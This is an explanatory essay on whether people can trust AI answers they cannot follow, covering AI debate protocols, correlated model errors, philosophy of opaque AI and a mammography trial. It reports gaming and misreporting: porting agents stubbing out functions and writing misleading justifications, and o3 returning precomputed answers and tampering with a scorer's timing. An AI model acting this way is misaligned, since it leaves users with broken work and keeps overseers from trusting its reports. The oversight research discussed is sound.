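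The Bun port gives evidence both for and against trusting AI explanations of code. When Sumner told the agents to make the code compile, some of them replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. The agents also began adding long comments that justified doubtful workarounds, and a reader who trusted those comments would have kept bad code. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. But the reviewer that found the connection fault correctly explained how the library would misuse the memory, and its explanation led to a fix.

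Shen and Tamkin's results also suggest that an AI's explanations can be accurate enough to learn from, since some of the people who asked for them did well on a quiz with known answers. But Trio has documentation written by people who understand it, and the AI could draw on that. A program that an AI has just written may have no such documentation.

These examples do not show how often an AI explains unfamiliar code correctly. A developer can test a particular explanation by using it to predict what a change to the code will do, then making the change. She needs to be good at finding errors to choose a change that could expose a mistaken explanation and to recognise a wrong result. Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind on this skill. A company that expects to ask AI for explanations later should therefore have some of its developers keep practising finding faults without AI.

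## Checking an answer piece by piece: experiments with people and AI

No one at Bun could have read a million new lines of code in 11 days, but a thousand people could have read a thousand lines each in an afternoon. If none of them found a mistake, users would have some reason to trust the program, even though nobody would understand all of it. AI safety researchers are interested in dividing work like this because they want people to be able to supervise AI systems whose answers are too long or difficult for one person to follow.

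### What a second check is worth

Take an argument of 1,000 steps that reaches its conclusion only if every step is sound. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the people who check the steps miss 10 percent of flaws. After the check, a given step has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of containing a flaw that nobody noticed. The chance that no flaw survives anywhere is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent.

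Now a second group checks every step again. If its members also miss 10 percent of flaws, regardless of what the first group found, the chance rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. But a flaw that got past one careful reader is probably hard to see. If the second group misses 60 percent of what the first group missed, the chance is 0.9994¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. At that rate, getting past 90 percent would take five extra groups instead of one.

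Checkers also object to correct steps. If they do so 1 percent of the time, a flawless argument of 1,000 steps will draw about ten objections, and someone has to settle them. A person who sees only one step also cannot notice a danger that comes from how two parts interact, as MCAS and its sensor did.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to get independent checks on software by having several people write the same program separately. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether the versions fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs.

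Every version was right more than 99 percent of the time. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times.

Programmers do not have to copy one another to produce this result. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs but never on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a given pair will fail together on one input in a million, but the pair actually fails together on

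0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of inputs, or one in 10,000. A vote among three versions still helps. It reduces the failures from 1,000 per million inputs to about 280, though independent versions would have reduced them to about three.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the programmers' mistakes and concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent these joint failures. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper had limited its conclusion to the one program tested. But engineers who want to assume independence for another program have no good way to confirm it. According to Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software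 Reliability*, testing cannot justify the assumption for software that has to be extremely reliable. Joint failures of such programs would be so rare that finding them would take too much testing, the same problem as with the three billion flying hours.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Writing many versions of the same program used to be too expensive for most purposes. AI has made it cheap, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how people have started experimenting with the idea again. The benefit depends on AI models making different mistakes, but they often make the same ones.

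*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99 percent of the time. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more alike. Someone who uses the two best models to check each other may therefore get a less independent check than expected.

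Forecasting shows how little a third model can add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. Among human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size, and each pair has correlation *r*, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

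*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise the first figure above 1/0.77, or 1.3.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a multiple-choice test. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although on 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. If 15 models each had only a 75 percent chance of being right but made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

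The AI reviewers that checked Bun's new code were copies of the model that wrote it, so they probably shared most of its blind spots.

### Ten minutes each

Before people can check or solve anything in pieces, someone has to divide it into pieces that make sense separately. In 2018, the research organisation Ought studied how hard this is. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the experiment, in which programmers worked on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Solving such a puzzle takes some mathematical insight and a working program.

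Each player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and work on the code, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours (288 turns) in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes to solve a puzzle.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made good progress, but one line of their program set a digit wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the code, and ten minutes was too short for that. One participant remembers spending the whole turn reading some ten-page documents. This participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A player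 could write that test without knowing what it was for, but the earlier player had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that the test would help.

The experiment does not show how well a practised team could do. Most volunteers had little time to develop a method, and Goldhaber and Evans did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone. The experiment tested whether people could produce an answer in pieces. The volunteers never had to judge whether a finished answer was right, because Project Euler's website checks answers automatically.

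### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020) tested that kind of judgment with film reviews. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, such as a small claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges approved every step.

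The experiment covered 49 reviews and collected 2,722 judgments. Without any argument, people could only guess. With the two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right about 69 percent of the time. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results, and other reasonable rules gave 55 or 59 percent.

Judges accepted few true claims because an argument passes only if they approve every step. An average argument had about four steps. If judges approve a sound step 80 percent of the time, a sound four-step argument passes only 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the time. Longer arguments would do worse unless the judges became much more reliable.

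One false claim that the judges accepted was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Elsewhere the review mentioned that one of them had graduated from college, but critics could use only short quotations, which made this hard to convey. Ought examined nine such errors under one set of rules, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. A person who sees only one step can tell whether the evidence in front of her is good, but she may not know what else the review contains.

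### How AI debate works

Letting the critic explain an objection would solve part of this problem. AI debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, allows this. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question. One supports its answer with several smaller claims, and the other chooses the claim it considers wrong. The first then supports that claim with still smaller ones, and they continue until they disagree about something a person can easily check. If each round halves the disputed part of a 1,000-step argument, they reach a single step after ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

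Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for one input. The first AI defends the function by tracing its calculation. The second disputes one line of the trace, which uses a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can settle this point by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

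The person now knows whether the critic's objection was correct, but still cannot explain the program. A failed objection is a good reason to trust the program only if the critic would have found any serious flaw.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Critics cannot always find the error in a wrong argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report having people debate physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say where.

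They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. An honest opponent knows that at least one claim about a range is false, but to identify it she would have to come close to factoring the number. If she picks a range at random, it will almost certainly contain no factor, and the judge will decide against her.

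A judge could learn to distrust this trick, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that it would cause trouble in practice. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, a debater starts with the answer he must defend. He looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He argues that this claim supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, he has either reached something true or collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost any conclusion.

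Honest experts can also need long arguments in which one mistake would ruin the conclusion, and a dishonest critic can claim that there must be a mistake somewhere. It is then hard for the judge to tell a sound argument from a flawed one, because almost any step that someone checks is correct in both. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can rely on debate only when the argument is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or when its conclusion would still hold despite a few flaws.

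### Making the critic give odds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that lets the critic express doubt without locating the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into claims. The critic, called the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and it earns a reward only if it is right.

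Suppose the prover makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. For simplicity, suppose a person then checks whichever claim the prover chooses. If the prover picks one at random and says the estimate is too low, it gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains

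0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

In an ordinary debate, the critic would have had to find the false claim, and the prover would have won nine times out of ten with the same argument. Here the estimator can also report that the ten claims are not *all* true, so the prover gets no credit for the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an estimator can stop a dishonest prover from winning in this way without vastly more computing power, provided the prover makes only a few claims at a time.

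An honest prover can lose under this protocol if its conclusion depends on many uncertain claims all being true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. Suppose each claim in an argument has at most a small probability *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the probability that its conclusion changes as a result is at most *ρ* × *ε*.

For example, suppose 8 of 12 clinical trials favour a drug. The majority disappears only if at least two of those eight are wrong. The expected number of wrong trials among them is at most 8*ε*, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 8*ε*/2 = 4*ε*, even if the trials share their mistakes. This argument has a *ρ* of 4. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a *ρ* of 1,000, so a doubt of one in 1,000 about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Long mathematical proofs are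 like this, though a proof assistant can check their every step. The protocol is better suited to scientific and legal questions, where many separate pieces of evidence often support the same answer.

If the prover cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer even when the answer is true. This is safer than accepting a false answer, but people would lose answers they could have used. An early version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the paper's present authors found and corrected the error.

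When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether hidden flaws are a problem for methods that break arguments into pieces. She was more excited about experiments that would make debate work in practice.

### Results with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The experiments used ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, which would consist of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them in three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. They read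 the whole debate, so the experiments did not test whether people can judge an answer from one disputed step.

About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic, which is why some groups did worse than guessing at first.

| What participants had to help them | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser, which argued for an assigned statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
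| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with a majority vote of several people | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs. Combining several people's votes helped further, but discussing the debate in a group did not. People who read a debate on their own were still wrong more than four times in ten. Their final accuracy was about nine points higher than that of people with a single adviser, but with roughly a hundred people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Across the debate and discussion groups, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, though only 28 percent of judgments were that confident.

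An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate improved human judgment, by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser slightly reduced it. In both studies, however, the adviser had to defend whichever side the researchers assigned. People who consult an AI usually ask for its best answer, which is right more often than an assigned side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared giving human judges extra help with simply asking the model for its best answer, and found that the help gave no overall advantage. According to the paper, no known public test had shown any such method doing better with human judges and a leading AI model. Debate may still be useful when people have reason to think the AI is trying to mislead them, because they then can't get its best answer by asking.

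The task may also get harder for people as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared several ways of supervising a stronger AI, each set up as a game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the supervised AI became stronger.

If people cannot judge enough debates, weaker AI models might judge them instead. Carro and colleagues found mixed results when AI models did this. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. Increasing a panel from three AI judges to seven did not make it significantly more accurate.

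The mix of models on a panel mattered more. The researchers gave some judges true beliefs about a topic and others false ones, then let them discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time, but a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed several models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. Discussion in these mixed panels raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

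## Whether reliance on experts justifies reliance on AI

If a panel of AI models judged debates between other AI models, people would be relying on AI both to produce answers and to check them. Defenders of such reliance often say it is nothing new, since a patient already relies on a radiologist, who relies on the physicists who calibrated the scanner. Philosophers of science disagree about the comparison. Some hold that people may rely on anything that good tests have shown to be accurate, while others think experts provide more than accuracy.

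### Calculations too long for anyone to follow

Scientists relied on computations they could not follow long before today's AI. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, distinguished opacity that a person could overcome from opacity that she could not. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope's software sharpens an image could learn, or ask the programmer. A large climate simulation is *essentially* opaque to her, because human limits prevent her from knowing every step that matters. Checking a billion calculations at one per second, without sleep, would take nearly 32 years.

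Humphreys compared the opacity of a simulation to that of a scientific collaboration in which "no one person understands all of the process", but he noted that the opacity has a different source in each. A physicist can ask a colleague about the colleague's step, but has nobody to ask about the middle steps of a simulation because nobody has followed them.

By this definition even Deep Blue was essentially opaque, although its engineers could reportedly explain every number in the program. Researchers may gradually find out what the numbers in a neural network stand for, but no discovery will let a person follow all the arithmetic.

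### The case for relying on tested accuracy

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply reliabilism to such computations. They argue that scientists can justifiably believe a simulation's result if the simulation consistently gives reliable results, and they name four kinds of evidence that it does. For a simulation of a bridge in high wind, these might be:

- **Verification and validation.** Programmers check that the software solves its equations correctly, and engineers compare its results with measurements from real bridges.
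- **Robustness.** Engineers vary the assumptions slightly and see whether the result survives.
- **Track record.** They look at where similar simulations have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** People who understand bridges judge whether the model and its results make sense.

People can follow the checks even though the calculation itself stays opaque. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) presents this approach as a theory of algorithms in general.

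In *Of opaque oracles*, Ortmann (2025) argues that dependence on opaque AI raises no new problem, and gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind could not have fitted the program to unpublished shapes, so the result was good evidence of reliability even though no one could say how the program had arrived at a particular shape.

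Ortmann concludes that scientists who use an opaque system need it to be reliable, but need not trust that anyone understands it. Ortmann adds that trustworthy researchers must have tested it properly. A biologist who uses AlphaFold still depends on people, such as the organisers who chose the test proteins and scored the predictions.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established principles, and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. It rejects the third, drawing on Alexander Bird's view that knowledge can belong to science as a whole. A biologist who learns a protein's shape from AlphaFold may still not understand why the protein folds that way.

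### Koskinen and Peters on who can answer for an AI

In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) thinks such accounts leave out trust. She starts from Hardwig's view that scientists who cannot check one another's work have to trust one another. According to the philosopher Annette Baier, trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. If a climber's rope snaps and the manufacturer had faked its safety tests, the manufacturer betrayed her, but the rope did not.

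On this view, scientists may use an instrument they don't understand as long as someone trustworthy does understand it and takes responsibility for it. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders in this way. Koskinen argues that nobody can fill this role for an essentially opaque AI, because even its developers cannot fully understand how it works.

Koskinen is also concerned about value judgments. A cancer-screening method has to balance missed cancers against false alarms, and doctors who adopt it trust its designers to have chosen an acceptable balance. A trained network may make such trade-offs without anyone having chosen them. It may also fail in unexpected ways. She describes a small, brightly coloured patch that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. When they placed it in a scene, the classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, almost regardless of what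 else was there.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that she asks too much by requiring the person who takes responsibility to understand everything that matters inside the system. Peters thinks it is enough that the person can design, monitor and control the system so that it works reliably. Parents, for example, are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, though they don't fully understand why he does it and his brain is more complex than any AI.

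Scientists are also opaque, even to themselves, so Peters argues that no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions if that required full understanding. Scientific communities deal with this opacity through training, reviews and repeated experiments, and developers can test AI systems in similar ways. Peters also warns that Koskinen's standard could excuse companies from responsibility for products whose design they chose.

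The example of the child supports Peters's view of who should pay for a mistake. It gives weaker support for his view of when people should rely on the system, since nobody would follow a three-year-old's advice just because his parents had agreed to pay for the consequences. A developer must be able to keep the system reliable to take responsibility in Peters's sense, so people still need to know whether the developer's tests are good enough. The comparison with scientists' own minds is more persuasive, because it shows that people already accept conclusions without a full account of how someone reached them.

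Peters also points out that scientists can often avoid the problem. A simple, transparent model may predict as well as a neural network when people have already organised the data into meaningful categories. Scientists can also use an opaque model to generate a hypothesis, then test that hypothesis in the usual way.

One can accept opaque AI without agreeing with Ortmann that nothing about it is new. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically novel, so comparing it to an instrument or a colleague does not settle whether that reliance is justified.

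### Heidari and Mohseni's two-part test

Heidari and Mohseni concede more to supporters of AI than Koskinen does. They assume, for the sake of argument, that AI does the main work of research more efficiently than people do, with fewer mistakes and less bias. They still think people should lead research, because one essential aim of science is for a community of people to understand the world and pass that understanding on. In reply to Ortmann, they say that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for this aim.

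They also use this aim to answer the objection that depending on others is normal. When a physicist relies on a colleague, someone in the community still understands the result, and others can question that person and dispute the answer. If no person understands an AI's result, the community has no such person to question.

A further objection is that scientists gave up understanding parts of their own work long before AI. Most physicists use instruments without being able to work out the theory behind them, and most researchers leave their statistics to software whose calculations they could not do by hand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when individuals stopped doing such tasks, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers. Earlier tools also automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the whole job, including the criticism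 that would reveal its mistakes.

Fogbank is an exception to the usual pattern, because its makers passed their skills on to almost nobody before they left and had never understood the role of the impurity. But it also supports the reply, because the missing knowledge became expensive as soon as the process had to change.

From their view of science, Heidari and Mohseni derive two requirements for giving a research task to AI:

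1. **Human understanding.** The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and dispute the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

How far reliance on experts justifies reliance on AI depends on the task. In a review of many clinical trials, AI can search for papers and screen them, because most of the understanding comes from combining the results. An anthropologist cannot hand over to AI her conversations with the people she studies, because she learns about them through her relationship with them. AI can check a proof that a mathematician wrote, but if AI also wrote the proof, a successful check does not mean that anyone understands it.

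Nobody can see whether a researcher thought of an interpretation before asking an AI. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want institutions to test what people can do without AI. A doctoral student might perform an analysis in front of her examiners, and authors might have to defend their claims under questioning from reviewers.

They also propose labelling a finding *verified* if it has passed a check that the field accepts, and *understood* if people can also explain, defend and dispute it. Authors would have to say when an AI-found result is only verified, and when their own argument relies on such a result. Funders would pay people to explain these results, starting with those that many others depend on, or whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse.

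The Riemann hypothesis shows how the labels would work. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming that it is true. After the checks of November 2026, they could stop treating it as an assumption, but they should have noted that nobody could yet explain the proof. That single label would soon have been too crude, because Rubinstein's guide explained part of the argument and left thirteen statements unproved. A list of the steps nobody can explain would be more useful to someone who wants to build on the result or repair it.

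### The cost in lives

Suppose AI working alone could develop a treatment in one year, but a team that insisted on understanding each stage of the research would need two. If the treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, the extra year would result in 10,000 more deaths.

Heidari and Mohseni reply first that, under their test, doctors can still prescribe a treatment once trials have shown that it works, while researchers look for the explanation. But this doesn't help if the insistence on understanding delays the trials. For such cases they allow an "urgent-need track", in which researchers can leave even the interpretation of results to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, the researchers must disclose what they did, and explaining the result must take priority afterwards.

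The condition about exceptional stakes is hard to defend. A new epidemic that threatened 10,000 lives would probably qualify as exceptional, but a familiar cancer that kills 10,000 people every year might not, even though each death matters as much. A legislature could approve urgent research on all deadly diseases in advance, but then the exception would cover much of medicine.

Heidari and Mohseni have a better answer in their claim that understanding lets people anticipate and correct failures. Suppose the extra year of research has a 5 percent chance of revealing a hidden danger that would have killed 100,000 people. On average it saves

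0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000 lives,

which is half of what it costs. If the chance is 20 percent, it saves 20,000, or twice what it costs. People can rarely estimate such a chance, because the danger is one they have not thought of. But they can often tell how far the harm could spread before anyone noticed. There is little reason to delay a treatment that doctors give to dying patients under close observation and can stop at any time, and much more reason to delay a chemical that a government plans to add to the water supply. Heidari and Mohseni accept that resources spent on explaining results that already work will not go towards finding new ones.

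### Medicines that worked before anyone could explain them

Patients took aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. They were right to take it because it relieved their pain, but the explanation was useful too. Further research showed that aspirin permanently disables an enzyme that helps blood platelets form clots, and that platelets cannot replace the enzyme. This explains why a small daily dose can prevent clots, and why the effect lasts for days after a patient stops taking it, until the body has made new platelets.

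Psychiatrists still cannot fully explain how lithium steadies a patient's mood, but they understand a good deal about how the treatment can go wrong. They know that the kidneys remove lithium and that too much is poisonous, so they measure its level in the blood and warn patients that dehydration or ibuprofen can raise it.

Clinical trials are good evidence about drugs for several reasons. Doctors don't need to know how a drug works to see whether a patient recovers. Researchers assign the drug at random, so the patients who receive it are not healthier to begin with than those who don't. The pills sold next year will be chemically the same as those in the trial, and they cannot learn what the trial measures.

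Doctors learn much less from trials about patients unlike those who took part. In the late 1950s, doctors began giving thalidomide, a sedative that seemed very safe, to pregnant women. Nobody had properly tested its effects on a foetus, and it harmed more than 10,000 children, many of whom had severely shortened arms or legs.

### The Swedish mammography trial

AI for breast screening can meet most of the conditions that make drug trials informative. From April 2021 to December 2022, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly divided nearly 106,000 Swedish women into two groups for a trial called MASAI. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Europe. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas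 for the radiologists to examine.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The researchers published the figures for interval cancers, the trial's main measure, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a woman's clear screening result but before her next screening is due. They often grow fast, and some were visible on a mammogram that radiologists had judged normal.

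The rate of interval cancers was about 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the numbers were small, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI if they could rule out a 20 percent increase, and they did. They showed that AI is not much worse than a second radiologist, but not that it reduces interval cancers. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings with AI.

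The trial has not measured deaths, so it does not show how many lives were saved by finding 76 more cancers. Interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. The trial also used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists in one country.

The trial is still strong evidence for using AI this way. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, and doctors could check a suspected cancer with a tissue sample without knowing why the AI had marked it. The trial did not test using the AI without a radiologist.

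A good result across 53,000 women may not settle what a doctor should do about one of them. *The epistemic cost of opacity* (2025) argues that when the stakes are high and a doctor could not tell if an opaque system had malfunctioned, she doesn't gain knowledge from its output, because she is merely lucky when it is right. This seems too strict, because she also can't tell from a blood-test result whether the laboratory's machine was faulty. But laboratories regularly check their machines for faults using samples with known values, and hospitals could check AI in the same way using old mammograms whose outcomes they know.

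Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make a related point about doctors who work with AI. People can calculate how accurate such a team was only once they know the right answers, so the figure does not tell a doctor whether to follow the AI in the case before her. They treat past accuracy as one sign of reliability among several. An average can also conceal a group of patients for whom the system works badly. If an AI finds 85 percent of cancers in most women but 40 percent in a group that accounts for one cancer in 20, it still finds

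0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 40 ≈ 83 percent

overall.

### When the task is new

Under reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that produced it is, but every process belongs to many types. When the Swedish system scores a mammogram, the process might be "AI reading a mammogram", "this version of this program reading an image from this machine", or "this program reading an image of a woman with breast implants". Accuracy may differ between these types, and reliabilism does not determine which one counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

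It is also a practical problem, which Airbus faced when engineers had to decide whether the A320's long record still applied after the L104 update. People need some idea of what affects a system's performance to decide which differences matter, so test results cannot entirely replace understanding. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that a responsible judgment of reliability also depends on the people involved and what is at stake, and usually requires institutions to divide the work. For example, a doctor cannot run her own trial, so a regulator has to tell her which patients and machines the evidence covers.

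A program that reads mammograms does one job, but a general-purpose AI may both write contracts and plan experiments, and a good record at one of these tasks is little evidence of skill at the other. Lange therefore argues that users should defer to an AI only in fields where people have validated it.

### When the system learns to pass the test

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding work that passes an automatic check, so if cheating passes, they may train the system to cheat. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, found a clear example of cheating in 2025. It asked o3, an OpenAI model, to make a program run faster. Instead, the model wrote code that looked up the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. The code also interfered with how the scorer measured time.

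In June 2026 METR reported on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's score varied greatly depending on how METR counted cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of each length:

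| Time a person would need | Solved honestly | Passed by cheating | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The model's horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This is 4 hours if cheating counts as failure, 16 hours if it counts as success, and roughly 7 hours if the tasks on which the model cheated are left out.

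How to count cheats depends on what people want to know. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure could underestimate its capability. But someone who needs the work done gets nothing useful from a cheat and should count it as a failure.

People cheat on tests too. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its pollution only then. About 11 million cars had the software. Researchers in West Virginia exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road, and American courts later sent two of the company's employees to prison. The case supports Ortmann because better tests revealed the cheating, and it supports Koskinen because investigators could find people who knew about it and hold them responsible.

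Testers can make cheating harder by keeping the scoring program out of the AI's reach, using new tasks and examining how the AI got its result. They must understand the task to examine the AI's method, and checking the answer alone isn't enough, because o3's program returned the correct one. A proof assistant is harder to cheat because it checks every step, which is partly why mathematicians could accept the Navier–Stokes theorem before they understood its proof.

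### What an expert provides besides accuracy

A radiologist who reads a mammogram can also answer questions about it, be held liable for mistakes, give an opinion independent of her colleague's, and train other radiologists. AI can provide some of these things better than it can provide others.

AI is already good at answering questions and is available at any hour, but it is hard to know whether its explanations are true. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a trustworthy AI must show that it is competent, behave with intellectual honesty and allow people to prove it wrong. If an AI says that a white spot is a harmless calcium deposit, a radiologist can check by taking another image or a tissue sample. She has less to check if the AI gives only a score of 7.

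Liability is different, because an AI has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. Heidari and Mohseni observe that AI systems stake no reputation on their claims, though their developers can be held to account. The law could make a developer pay for faults in its system and a hospital pay for using the system on patients outside the group it was tested on. This would compensate patients and give both organisations a reason to be careful, without requiring anyone to understand the whole network. Liability works less well if the organisations cannot foresee or prevent the mistake.

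Whether an AI gives an independent opinion depends on whose opinion it is compared with. Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so a second model may add little to the first. But an AI and a radiologist learn to read mammograms in very different ways, and the AI may detect cancers that two radiologists with similar training would both miss. The higher detection rate in the Swedish trial is consistent with this. One radiologist's bad habits affect only her own patients, but if every hospital bought the same AI system, a single fault could affect all their patients at once.

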